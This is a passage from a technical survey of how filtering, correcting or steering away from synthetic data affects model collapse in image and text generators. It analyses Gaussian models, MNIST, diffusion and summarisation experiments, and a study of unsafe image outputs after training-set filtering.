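Reweighting explains what happens to a mix of pictures, but not whether a filter makes a generator more accurate. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this with a verifier that may be wrong. Their simplest case is again a Gaussian, this time with a known variance σ², so that the generator has only the mean μ to learn:

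1. Estimate the mean from n₀ real samples. Call the result m₀.
2. Draw synthetic samples from a Gaussian with mean m₀ and variance σ².
3. Let the verifier accept the samples that lie between two limits, a and b.
4. Average the n₁ accepted samples. This is the new estimate, m₁.

The expected squared error of m₁ has three parts:

E(m₁ − μ)² = E[Var(m₁ | m₀)] + Var(E[m₁ | m₀]) + (E[m₁] − μ)².

The first term is the sampling error of the synthetic batch, which shrinks as n₁ grows. The middle term is the error in m₀ that remains after filtering. The last term is the verifier's bias, which more synthetic data cannot reduce.

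Filtering reduces the middle term because it pulls the estimate towards the centre of the interval, c = (a + b)/2. To a good approximation, with a large synthetic batch,

m₁ ≈ v · m₀ + (1 − v) · c,

where v is the share of the variance that remains after cutting a Gaussian centred on c off at a and b. For an interval that reaches one standard deviation to either side, v is 0.29. The new estimate is then 29% the generator's and 71% the verifier's. If c happens to equal μ, the squared error falls to 0.29², or about 8%, of what it was, as if the developer had collected nearly twelve times as many real samples.

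A verifier with a moderate bias can still help, because averaging two imperfect estimates with unrelated errors often gives a better one. The table shows the expected squared error divided by that of the original estimate, for n₀ = 100, unlimited synthetic samples and an interval of one standard deviation to either side of c.

| Distance of the interval's centre from the true mean | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
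|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.12σ | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 0.3σ | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The original estimate has a typical error of 0.1σ, so the verifier in the middle row is slightly less accurate than the generator. One round of filtering still reduces the error by a fifth, but a second round makes the estimate worse than the original.

### Convergence to the verifier's estimate

The long-run column follows from a contraction argument. Write one round as

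mₖ₊₁ = T(mₖ) + noise,

where T(m) is the average of the accepted samples when the generator's mean is m and the batch is infinitely large. The slope of T at any point equals the share of the variance that remains after filtering. If a and b are both finite, this share never exceeds some number ρ below 1, so that

|T(m) − c| ≤ ρ · |m − c|.

Every round brings the estimate closer to c by at least this factor, wherever it starts. With nⱼ accepted samples in round j, Yi and colleagues obtain

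E(mₖ − c)² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E(m₀ − c)² + σ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ,

with the sum running from j = 0 to k − 1. The first term on the right shows that the influence of the original real data fades geometrically. The second is accumulated sampling error, which stays bounded for batches of constant size and vanishes if the batches keep growing. Without a filter, T(m) would simply be m, and nothing would counteract the random walk of the unfiltered loop.

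The true mean μ does not appear in this bound. The loop converges to the centre of what the verifier accepts, even if that centre differs from μ. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit. Even with a verifier centred exactly on μ, the loop needs several rounds, because each round removes only part of the remaining error.

If the verifier instead has only one limit and accepts every sample above it, the mean has no centre to converge to and rises without bound. An example is a filter that accepts any picture above a certain sharpness or colour saturation. If the generator's mean starts at the limit, it rises by 0.8σ in the first round and by a total of 1.7σ within five rounds. It then rises ever more slowly, because fewer samples fall below the limit.

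Yi and colleagues extend the theorem to linear regression, where the generator learns many coefficients. They choose the synthetic inputs so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems, each of which behaves like the Gaussian mean case. Their experiments with handwritten digits and news summaries also show early gains that level off.

For image generation, however, the most important quantity is the variance, which the model treats as known and fixed, so the generator cannot lose variety. If each new Gaussian also adopted the variance of the accepted samples, and the interval were perfectly centred and extended one original standard deviation on either side, the variance would fall to 29% of its original value in the first round and 14% after five, even with unlimited samples. The filter would make the mean almost exactly right but remove most of the variety. Yi and colleagues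 acknowledge that measuring success by the distance to one correct set of parameters does not distinguish quality from diversity.

### How many errors a verifier may let through

Some verifiers check whether an answer or label is right, and *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) calculates how good such a verifier has to be. In the paper's model, the inputs are real and each belongs to one of two equally common classes. A generator supplies the labels and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A linear classifier then trains on the accepted examples.

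With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfect if

p < p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and always wrong if p is above p*. Here "perfect" means as good as the best possible classifier for the task. The threshold has a simple explanation. The accepted set contains correct and wrong labels in proportion to (1 − p)φ and pψ, and p* is the error rate at which the two are equal. Below it, the correct labels outvote the wrong ones.

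Without a filter, φ = ψ = 1, so the generator can get just under half of its labels wrong. With a perfect verifier, ψ = 0, so the generator only needs to be right some of the time. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has p* = 0.75, so the generator could get 70% of its labels wrong and the new classifier would still learn the task perfectly, given enough data.

This is encouraging for training classifiers, but the argument does not apply to generators. In the last example, 44% of the accepted labels are wrong. A classifier can learn the majority pattern and ignore the rest, but a generator that learns its training distribution faithfully would reproduce the errors at the same rate. If 44% of the accepted "heron" pictures show some other bird, about 44% of the "heron" pictures it generates will too.

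Repeated filtering can still help the generator. Under the reweighting rule, each round multiplies the odds of an error by ψ/φ, which is one third here. An error rate of 70% therefore falls to 44% after one round, 21% after two and 8% after three. The reweighting also favours the correct pictures that the verifier accepts most often, so the generator may lose variety as it becomes more accurate.

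The ratio ψ/φ depends on how the verifier's errors relate to the generator's, as well as on how many errors the verifier makes. If the verifier is a copy of the generator and accepts every label it would have given itself, it accepts all of the generator's errors. Then φ = ψ = 1, and filtering has no benefit. A stronger model is not always a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues filtered summaries written by Llama 2, using the stronger Llama 3 as the verifier worked hardly better than random selection. Developers can estimate φ and ψ on a small sample with known answers before training, so p* is useful even where the theorem does not strictly apply.

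The theorem requires the verifier to judge each example independently. Yi and colleagues also object that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores how a generator's errors depend on its inputs. In their own model, performance changes gradually with the verifier's quality instead of jumping from complete failure to perfection, as it does in the theorem. That jump comes from combining unlimited data with a binary choice, and a practical filter is unlikely to show such a sharp change.

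### Stricter filters and noisier generators

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove that even for linear regression, it can be better for a perfect verifier to be less strict than possible and for a generator to make more random errors than necessary.

The generator has d coefficients learned from n real examples, so its predictions have a typical error of about √(d/n). It produces m synthetic answers by adding random noise with standard deviation τ to its predictions. A verifier that knows the true regression line accepts an answer if it lies within δ of that line. The developer then refits the coefficients to the accepted answers.

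Without noise, all the generator's answers lie exactly on its own slightly wrong line. The verifier accepts those close to the true line, but they still lie on the wrong one, so refitting gives the same coefficients as before. With noise, the answers scatter to both sides of the generator's line, and the verifier can keep those in which the noise cancels the generator's error.

The one-dimensional calculation from Yi and colleagues shows how much this helps. When δ is small compared with τ, the share of the variance that remains after filtering is about (δ/τ)²/3, so one round multiplies the squared error by about (δ/τ)⁴/9. Sheen and Zhou prove a very similar bound for repeated rounds with d coefficients, in which the original error shrinks each time by a factor of at most

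2(δ/τ)⁴ / 9,

provided that δ/τ is small enough, the batches are large enough, and the generator's initial error is no larger than the noise. In the one-dimensional case with δ = τ/2, the verifier accepts 38% of the answers and removes more than 99% of the squared error in a single round.

Too much noise adds sampling error of order dδτ/m, so an intermediate noise level is best. If the noise is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the generator's error, verification barely changes the error, however many samples the developer generates. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise with the sampling temperature of a language model. The nearest equivalent in an image generator may be guidance, because strong guidance makes the candidates so alike that a filter has little to choose from.

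Strictness can raise the error when the developer refits only some of the coefficients and freezes the others, much as people often fine-tune only part of a large model to save computation. If s of the d coefficients are free, one part of the error, in a large batch with τ well above √(d/n), is of the order of

(sτ/m) · (δ + (d − s)/(nδ)).

As δ gets smaller, the first term in the brackets falls but the second rises. The frozen coefficients keep their old errors, which affect every accepted answer. A stricter verifier cannot remove these errors, and it leaves fewer answers to average them out over. The two terms balance at δ ≈ √((d − s)/n). With ten frozen coefficients and 2,000 real examples, the balance point is about 0.07, and tightening the filter much further makes the result worse.

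Leniency also helps when the verifier is biased. In the middle row of the table above, widening the interval from 1 to 1.6 standard deviations on either side lowers the error after one round from 0.81 to 0.59, because the new estimate depends less on the verifier and more on the real data.

Sheen and Zhou also ran a test on human ratings of sentence similarity. They refitted a linear model on top of a fixed language network, and error was again lowest at intermediate strictness and noise. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate its mechanism, because the human ratings used as correct answers are themselves noisy.

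These theorems require a verifier that can measure how far an answer is from the truth. This is realistic for arithmetic or for code with tests, but much less so for pictures, because a prompt such as "a heron at dusk" has no single correct picture. The target is a distribution of pictures, and judging one picture against it requires something like the density ratio, which is hard to estimate.

### How much information a classifier can add

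The theorems on filtering show that accepted samples carry information from the classifier, and that the acceptance rate limits how much. This gives a fairly exact answer to the puzzle posed by the data processing inequality.

Verine and colleagues show that a filter that accepts one candidate in K can raise the share of any kind of picture by a factor of at most K. For example, if one generated picture in 10,000 shows a heron and the filter keeps a tenth of the pictures, at most one in 1,000 accepted pictures can show a heron. Each accepted picture can therefore reveal at most log₂ K bits about the classifier, which is 3.3 bits for K = 10. Over 20,000 accepted pictures, this could add up to about 66,000 bits.

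The usefulness of those bits depends on the classifier's training data. A discriminator trained on the same real pictures as the generator can only restore what the generator failed to learn from them. Azadi and colleagues suggest that the generator may have missed something because training stopped too early, because the generator is too small, or because recognising a flaw is easier than avoiding it.

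A classifier trained on additional real data can add more information. In the digit experiment by Yi and colleagues, the generator started from 500 real digits, while the best verifier was trained on 60,000. Filtering gave the generator some of the information in the larger set, but a developer who has 60,000 digits could also train the generator on them directly. Filtering has a clearer advantage when the verifier relies on something that is not available as training data, such as human judgement or a program that tests code.

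New information can also come from the inputs. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the Llama 2 model improved after training on summaries it had selected itself. They attribute the improvement to the articles, since the model chose from a pool eight times as large as the one it had first learned from. In their arithmetic experiment, the model instead chose among several of its own answers to the same problem, and its accuracy did not improve.

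## Experiments that filter generated data before retraining

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits, in an experiment that has every part of the original proposal: a generator, a classifier that judges its output, and a new round of training on the pictures that pass. The generator was a small conditional variational autoencoder, which takes a label as input and draws that digit. The loop ran as follows:

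1. Train the generator on 500 real digits.
2. Train a discriminator on real digits, in the best case all 60,000 in the MNIST training set, and on an equal number of generated ones.
3. Have the generator draw each digit many times, and have the discriminator estimate how likely each picture is to be real.
4. For each digit, keep the 10% of pictures with the highest estimates, and retrain the generator on these alone.
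5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 40 rounds in all.

With the best discriminator, FID fell quickly at first and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator of the same design trained on all 60,000 real digits had an FID of 17.56. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed FID using a network trained on digits in place of Inception.

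The loop needs many candidates. One set of runs used 20,000 synthetic pictures per round. If that number counts only accepted pictures, as the paper's notation suggests, the generator had to produce 200,000 per round and eight million in total. Generating that many takes little compute for 28-by-28-pixel digits but would take a lot for a large diffusion model.

### What the discriminator had seen

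When Yi and colleagues trained the discriminator on fewer real digits, the generator stopped improving early, and the weakest discriminators made it worse. The loop thus transferred knowledge from the discriminator to the generator, but the gap in FID shows that some was lost.

Another test supports this reading. Yi and colleagues repeated the experiment with generators that started from 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or all 60,000 real digits. Filtering produced early gains for the generators that started from smaller sets. It produced none for the generator that started from all 60,000, although it prevented the collapse that occurred without a filter. Someone who trains both networks on the same collection, probably the most natural way to carry out the proposal, is in this last situation.

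The arrangement makes more sense if the generator can't be trained on the larger collection. A hospital might be willing to share a discriminator trained on its scans but not the scans, and another hospital with 500 scans could then use the discriminator to filter its own generator's output. The second hospital would get a better generator than it could from its own data alone, provided the discriminator is good and both hospitals see similar patients.

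### Selecting within each digit

Yi and colleagues ranked the pictures separately for each digit because the digits that are easiest to draw would otherwise dominate the training set, as the ducks did when the filter accepted them more often than herons. This keeps the ten shares equal even if the discriminator scores some digits higher than others.

This filtering does not preserve the different ways of writing the same digit. For example, if the discriminator accepts sevens with a bar through them less often than plain ones, the barred sevens gradually disappear. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute the plateau in FID partly to the narrow range of the 500 starting digits and partly to the discriminator, which more often rejected the kinds of digit that are hard to generate.

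Yi and colleagues did not measure recall, but their results for the negative evidence lower bound suggest a loss of variety. This standard loss for variational autoencoders estimates how improbable real test digits are under a model. It is high for any real digit that the model could hardly produce, even if everything the model does produce looks excellent. In runs of 50 rounds, the loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Meanwhile, FID kept improving. One would expect this pattern from a generator that produces ever cleaner digits from a shrinking range. Yi and colleagues give a compatible explanation, that their discriminator rewards realistic appearance more than a good fit to the whole distribution.

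Yi and colleagues increased the training set by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic digits per round. The larger sets brought faster progress at first, but all three runs ended with nearly the same loss.

### A filter that mostly finds older pictures

In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of diffusion models. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity portraits, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels and divided into four classes by sex and whether the person was smiling. They trained the first model on the full collection, then fine-tuned it over five generations on 1,000 pictures at a time, drawn from a pool of real pictures and the output of all earlier models.

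Their filter relies on the first model's internal features. As a diffusion model removes noise from a picture, its middle layer computes a compressed description of that picture. In real data, the descriptions of different classes point in clearly different directions. Cai and colleagues measured this with the score

OLE = Σ_c ‖M_c‖∗ − ‖M‖∗,

where M_c is a matrix of the descriptions for class c, M combines all the classes, and ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The score is zero when the classes lie in perpendicular directions and grows as they overlap. In a loop that trained only on the newest output, it rose from generation to generation.

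But the score applies to a whole batch, and when batches mixed real and synthetic pictures, filtering by the score was hardly better than picking at random. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognise a real picture's class from its description. They scored each picture in the pool by the probability the classifier gave to that picture's own class, and kept the 1,000 with the highest scores. The classifier was trained only on the real pictures used to train the first generator. It has 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million in the diffusion model, and was trained only once.

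On digits and faces, the filtered loop had a lower FID than a loop that drew its 1,000 pictures at random from the same pool, and the two had similar precision and recall. On CIFAR-10, the filtered loop had about the same FID and higher precision, but lower recall. A filter that favours typical pictures is likely to lose some variety.

The improvement seems to come largely from the real pictures in the pool. Confidence scores fell with each generation, so the filter tended to select older pictures, and the real ones were the oldest. Random selection picked real pictures only in proportion to their share of the pool, which averaged about 30% over the five generations. A developer with a record of which pictures were real could select them without a classifier, but Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning on those alone. The filter is more useful when the pictures' origin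 is unknown, because it acts as a rough detector of AI images.

Cai and colleagues also mention a filter by Aithal and colleagues that needs no classifier. It measures how much a picture fluctuates while a diffusion model generates it and discards the pictures that fluctuate most, since they are often malformed. Filtering this way also stabilised a training loop, but it requires access to the generation process, which nobody has for pictures collected from the web.

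### A filter trained on the right answer

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, come close to testing how good a filter can be if it learns from perfect labels, though only with simulated data. The generator was a Gaussian in up to 25 dimensions whose mean they re-estimated in every round. They trained the filter, a small neural network, on 1,000 points drawn around the current estimate, with the 70% closest to the true mean labelled good and the rest bad. The training loss also penalised the network whenever the points it accepted failed to reduce, by a set fraction, the distance between the estimate and a reference estimate made from good points only.

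With this filter, the estimate moved towards the true mean. Without it, the estimate drifted away when the batches grew slowly. This is expected, because the labels in effect gave the filter the true mean, making it close to the unbiased verifier in the theory of Yi and colleagues. Han and colleagues list the need for a high-quality reference as a limitation, and for a simple Gaussian, having such a reference makes the loop unnecessary.

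According to the abstract, convergence also holds with batches of constant size. But the proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero over the rounds, which requires batches to keep growing, if only slowly. The simulations track only the mean, so they do not test whether the filter preserves variety.

### Correcting samples instead of rejecting them

In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) replaced each synthetic sample with a more plausible one, rather than discarding flawed samples as a filter does. They then trained on the replacements together with the original real data. They also extended the stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, showing that perfect correction would double the amount of synthetic data the theorem allows, to almost one synthetic sample for each real one.

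Their digit experiment used a diffusion model and 12,000 real digits. Before the loop began, they sorted the real pictures of each digit into 16 clusters and averaged each cluster. They corrected each synthetic digit by replacing it with the nearest of the 16 averages. After 50 generations with 18,000 synthetic digits in each training set, the uncorrected loop produced many illegible digits, while the corrected loop still produced readable ones. Correction generally lowered FID, and by more when the synthetic share was higher.

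This correction is extremely crude, since it can produce at most 160 different pictures, however many it is given. The 18,000 corrected digits were copies of those 160 averages, so nearly all the variety must have come from the 12,000 real digits, which stayed in every training set. Gillman and colleagues did not measure variety for the digits, but Cai and colleagues did when they used the method for comparison. They found reduced recall, and on CIFAR-10 the pictures became visibly uniform despite high precision.

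The main experiment of Gillman and colleagues uses a much better corrector. A diffusion model generated human movements, as sequences of skeleton poses, from descriptions such as "a person stands with feet wide". Retraining the model on its own output without correction made the figures float above the ground, push their feet through the floor or slide sideways for no reason. The researchers corrected each movement by having a simulated body imitate it as closely as possible in a physics simulator, where a foot cannot pass through the floor. The corrector therefore added information from the laws of physics and from whatever the imitation software had learned about human movement.

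The experiments ran for 50 generations with between 64 and 2,794 real movements, always keeping the real data. With 64 real movements and 64 synthetic ones, the uncorrected loop collapsed. FID and the diversity of the movements, measured separately, both drifted far from those of a model trained only on the real movements. The corrected loop stayed stable and eventually came close to that model. With 2,794 real movements and at most a quarter as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected loop did much less damage, so there was less to correct.

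The most important comparison is with the model trained only on real movements. After many generations, the corrected loop sometimes matched that model but did not clearly beat it. Correction kept the synthetic movements from doing harm, but there is little evidence that adding them improved the results.

*Ambient Dataloops* (2026) uses a diffusion model to partly restore flawed training pictures, trains the model on the restored versions, and repeats this for a few rounds. Full restoration would replace each picture with the model's own prediction, so the method stops early and treats the result as still noisy. The assumed noise level halves in each round. No outside verifier checks the restored pictures, and the paper warns that a bad choice of the number of rounds or the speed of restoration can make the model worse. It recommends the method mainly where data are scarce.

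### Steering away from the model's own output

A more radical approach keeps the synthetic data out of the final model's training set altogether. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models With Synthetic Data*, Sina Alemohammad, who also led the founding experiments with faces and digits, and four colleagues describe a method called SIMS:

1. Train a diffusion model on real pictures, or take an existing one.
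2. Generate about as many pictures as there are real ones.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the generated pictures, so that the copy gets slightly worse.
4. When generating new pictures, run both models at every step and push the result away from the copy.

A diffusion model's output at each step amounts to a direction in which the noisy picture should change, called the score. With s_r for the original model and s_s for the copy, SIMS uses

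s = (1 + ω) · s_r − ω · s_s,

where ω sets the strength of the push.

A Gaussian shows why this can work. Suppose the real mean is 10 and training always yields a mean 1 too low. The original model then has a mean of 9 and the copy has a mean of 8. With ω = 1, the formula gives 2 · 9 − 8 = 10, the correct mean. The same method can restore lost variety. If the true variance is 1 and training always shrinks the variance to 90% of its true value, the original model has a variance of 0.9, the copy has 0.81, and the combination has about 1.01.

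Extrapolation works only for errors that repeat. If the original model's mean is too low by chance, the copy's additional error is as likely to be upward as downward, and extrapolating from it adds noise. The method uses no classifier or other outside source, so the gain must come from information in the real pictures that ordinary training did not use.

SIMS performs very well on standard datasets. The table compares the FID of the original model, the same model with SIMS, and the best other method in the paper's comparison.

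| Real pictures | Original model | With SIMS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 1.97 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 2.39 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.58 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 pixels | 2.56 | 1.73 | 1.25 |

SIMS improved results with these synthetic pictures, but ordinary fine-tuning on them worsened the FID on the large ImageNet pictures from 2.56 to 6.07. SIMS needs more computation because it runs two models for every picture. The paper reports no separate measure of variety.

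Another method in the comparison uses a discriminator trained to tell the real training pictures from the model's output. Its gradients steer each picture towards realism during generation. This lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.97 to 1.77 and on the faces from 2.39 to 1.98. A classifier whose only real data is the generator's own training set can therefore help somewhat, which qualifies the digit result of Yi and colleagues. SIMS lowered the FID more on both datasets without a classifier.

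*Self-Improving Diffusion Models With Synthetic Data* also claims to be the first to prevent collapse in a loop with no outside information. Its evidence for a long loop comes from an experiment on a two-dimensional Gaussian. Each of 100 generations trained on the same 1,000 real points and some synthetic points from the previous generation. The next table gives the average long-run distance from the true distribution, divided by the distance in the first generation, so a value of 1 means no decline.

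| Synthetic points per round | Ordinary training | SIMS with the best ω |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.20 |

For images, the paper tests only one generation of training on polluted data. SIMS tolerated up to 30,000 synthetic images mixed with the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10, and up to 15,000 mixed with 70,000 real faces. Below these limits, it did slightly better than when the original training set contained no synthetic images, and the paper leaves the reason open. For each amount of pollution, the researchers chose the strength ω and the length of fine-tuning that gave the best FID. FID compares the output with real images, so the result still depended on clean real data. Choosing ω would be much harder in a loop where nobody knows which images are real.

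Cai and colleagues ran SIMS for five generations and found that its scores fluctuated and got worse. Their version differs from the original in ways that probably matter. They fine-tuned the copy on a mixture that included real pictures, so the method also pushed away from real data. They extrapolated in each generation from the previous extrapolation, which lets errors build up, and they chose ω only once, after the first generation. Their result is a reason not to repeat SIMS carelessly, but it does not refute the original claim.

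SIMS can still use a classifier to change the mix of images a model generates. The original face model generated women and men about equally often. To raise the share of women, the researchers labelled synthetic faces with a classifier, assembled a set that was 70% male, and fine-tuned the copy on it. Steering generation away from this copy raised the share of women to about 68%, and the FID improved for both sexes. A developer could restore a rare kind of picture the same way, by training the copy on a set in which that kind is even rarer.

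*Neon* (2025) avoids running two models by extrapolating the weights. It briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the model's own output, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute, and then moves the original weights in the direction opposite to the change fine-tuning made. In a two-dimensional Gaussian example, this helped about as much as fine-tuning on four times as much real data.

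### Preference scores for text-to-image models

For text-to-image models, an obvious verifier is a network that predicts which pictures people like, such as PickScore or HPSv2. Both learned from large collections of human choices between pictures, which contain information the generator lacks. But like most classifiers, they can't detect a lack of variety.

Most experiments with these scores tune the generator directly to raise them, instead of retraining it on selected pictures. Ferbach and colleagues found that repeated selection shifts a generator towards the same pictures as one common form of this tuning. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the direction of the shift that selection causes, though its size could differ.

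According to *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), earlier studies showed that tuning a model too far towards a higher score often reduces variety and can also make the content unrecognisable. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the tuned model loses all its variety. It compares six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn by SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, with six by the same model after tuning on PickScore. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this reduces the gain in score.

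The way training uses the score also affects variety. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) tuned a model to draw more attractive pictures of a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. It compared PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with LOOP, which draws several pictures per prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. PPO gave the least varied pictures for all four animals. LOOP with four pictures per prompt reached the highest scores and kept much more of the variety, and drawing more pictures per prompt improved both scores and variety. Four animals are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a high score doesn't always require less variety.

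These studies usually measure variety as the average distance between pairs of pictures in the feature space of a network such as CLIP. This measure needs no real photographs, so a developer can compute it after each round of selection. However, it can be higher for a generator that makes only a few distinct pictures than for one that makes many. Suppose a generator can produce only two pictures of an octopus, a distance of 1 apart, and draws each half the time. The average distance is 0.5, which is higher than for a generator that draws a thousand different octopuses at typical distances of 0.4.

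### Summaries judged against reference answers

A verifier for text can sometimes compare the output with a known answer. When there is no known answer, choosing a verifier is difficult. In the summarization experiment by Feng and colleagues, even using a stronger language model to select summaries was hardly better than selecting them at random. According to Yi and colleagues, the theory in *Escaping Collapse* (Amin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the filter is reliable. The "weak" in the paper's subtitle, *The Strength of Weak Data*, refers to the data, not the filter.

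Yi and colleagues filtered generated summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. They first fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles in the training set, and a program scored each summary by ROUGE-1, which counts the words it shares with the human summary. They then retrained the model on the top-scoring eighth. The score on test articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, whereas without the filter it fluctuated around its starting value.

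As with the digits, the verifier had far more information than the generator. It could use the human summaries for the whole training set, eight times as many as the generator was trained on.

The filter also could not choose between summaries of the same article, because the model always picked the most probable next word and so wrote only one summary per article in each round. It could only keep or drop whole articles, so it kept those that the model already summarised well, which are presumably the more formulaic ones. Yi and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries became more alike.

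## Studies in which the data come from a different model or from many models

The filters that helped most in these experiments used information that the generator lacked, such as 60,000 real digits or the laws of physics. A stronger generator can provide such information more directly by producing the whole training set. Researchers call the model that produces the data the teacher and the model trained on it the student.

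### Errors that the student inherits once

Take the mean of a Gaussian again. The teacher estimates it from N real samples, and the student averages m samples from the teacher. The two sampling errors add up, so the student's expected squared error is

σ² · (1/N + 1/m).

If the teacher was trained on a million real samples and generates 50,000 samples for the student, the student's estimate is as accurate as one from about 47,600 real samples. This is a large gain for a developer who has only 5,000 real samples.

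Systematic errors matter more in practice. If a strong guidance setting leaves the teacher's samples with 70% of the true variance, the student will have about 70% too, however many samples it trains on. This loss doesn't compound when a developer trains more students, because they all learn from the same unchanged teacher. In a loop where each model trains on the previous model's output, the same bias would leave only 17% of the variance after five rounds.

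The number of handovers between the real data and the final model therefore matters more than whether the data are synthetic. A model trained on a student's output, sampled in the same way, is down to 49%. A developer who downloads a public generator to use as a teacher may not be able to find out how many handovers came before it.

### Photographs compared with another generator's pictures

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared real and synthetic training pictures while converting Z-Image, a text-to-image model with a six-billion-parameter backbone, into a model that generates pixels directly. Z-Image itself generates a compressed picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. The converted model started from Z-Image's weights and trained on one of four sets: real pictures, pictures from Z-Image, pictures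 from a different generator, FLUX2-klein-9B, or a mixture of real and Z-Image pictures.

On two benchmarks that test how well pictures follow a prompt, the model improved most slowly when trained only on real pictures. It improved much faster on pictures from Z-Image, and faster by a smaller margin on pictures from FLUX2-klein-9B. But the model trained only on Z-Image's pictures reproduced Z-Image's flaws, such as malformed lettering. Adding high-quality real pictures corrected these flaws, and the mixture gave the best results overall.

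The comparison favours Z-Image's pictures because the student began with Z-Image's weights and had little to change. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weaker results with the other generator. Slow improvement on the real pictures doesn't show that they would have produced a worse model after longer training. The inherited faults in lettering are better evidence for the general case, because a student unrelated to Z-Image would have had the same faulty examples to learn from.

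Neither benchmark measures variety. An older experiment, *Fake it till you make it* (2022), did examine the variety of generated pictures, though it used them to train classifiers. Stable Diffusion's pictures of ImageNet classes had fewer settings and backgrounds than the real photographs, and they less often showed several objects of the same class. Adding a definition of the class to the prompt made the pictures more varied. Weaker guidance did too, but it slightly lowered their quality. Part of the gap in variety therefore comes from how people prompt and sample from the teacher, and a developer can reduce it before training the student.

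In a much larger experiment, reported in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-image model with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on up to 8 million pictures from FLUX and Midjourney. Its output closely matched those pictures, with an FID below 5, but had an FID of 26 to 28 against photographs from MSCOCO. The second figure reflects differences in subject matter as well as errors by FLUX and Midjourney. A fair test would need the same two figures for a model trained on photographs.

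A student also needs enough pictures from its teachers. Training on 100,000 pictures instead of 8 million did not worsen FID, but it roughly doubled a distance based on the features of another image-recognition network. Friedrich and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in what the pictures show.

### Unsafe pictures from a filtered training set

Friedrich and colleagues, who were mainly interested in safety, ran one of the clearest tests of what removing training pictures with a classifier can achieve. They used LlavaGuard, a model that labels pictures as safe or unsafe in nine categories, including violence, nudity and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures, or 1.2%. The researchers then built training sets with different shares of flagged pictures and kept everything else the same. They tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 90% of which were meant to provoke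 unsafe pictures.

When the training set contained no flagged pictures, LlavaGuard classified 16.6% of the model's outputs as unsafe. This rate rose to 20.6% with the original share of flagged pictures (1.2%), 25.5% with a 5% share, and 26.4% with a 9.6% share. On the harmless prompts it was about 1% regardless of the training set, so the higher rates show how a model responds to people who want unsafe pictures and are a poor guide to ordinary use.

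The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the same 96,000 unsafe pictures were part of a set of one million instead of eight million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, as one would expect if the generator learns how common each kind of picture is. Filtering did not measurably worsen FID or how well the pictures matched their prompts.

To find out why so many unsafe outputs remained, Friedrich and colleagues added three more classifiers and removed every picture that any of the four flagged. They also trained the model on photographs from the web.

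| Training pictures | Filter | Number | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | None | 7.94 million | 20.6% |
| Synthetic | LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Synthetic | LlavaGuard | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Synthetic | All four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Synthetic | All four classifiers | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real | LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

The three extra classifiers removed over a million more pictures but lowered the rate by only three percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can combine elements of individually safe pictures into unsafe ones. This is plausible, since a generator that might be able to draw a heron in the snow without an example could also draw a stabbing after training only on pictures of knives and people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training set would still contain any unsafe pictures that all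 four classifiers missed. But the differences between categories support the conclusion. Filtering had the largest effect on nudity and sexual content, which a model probably needs examples of to draw well, and little effect on hate and self-harm, which depend more on how the elements of a scene are combined.

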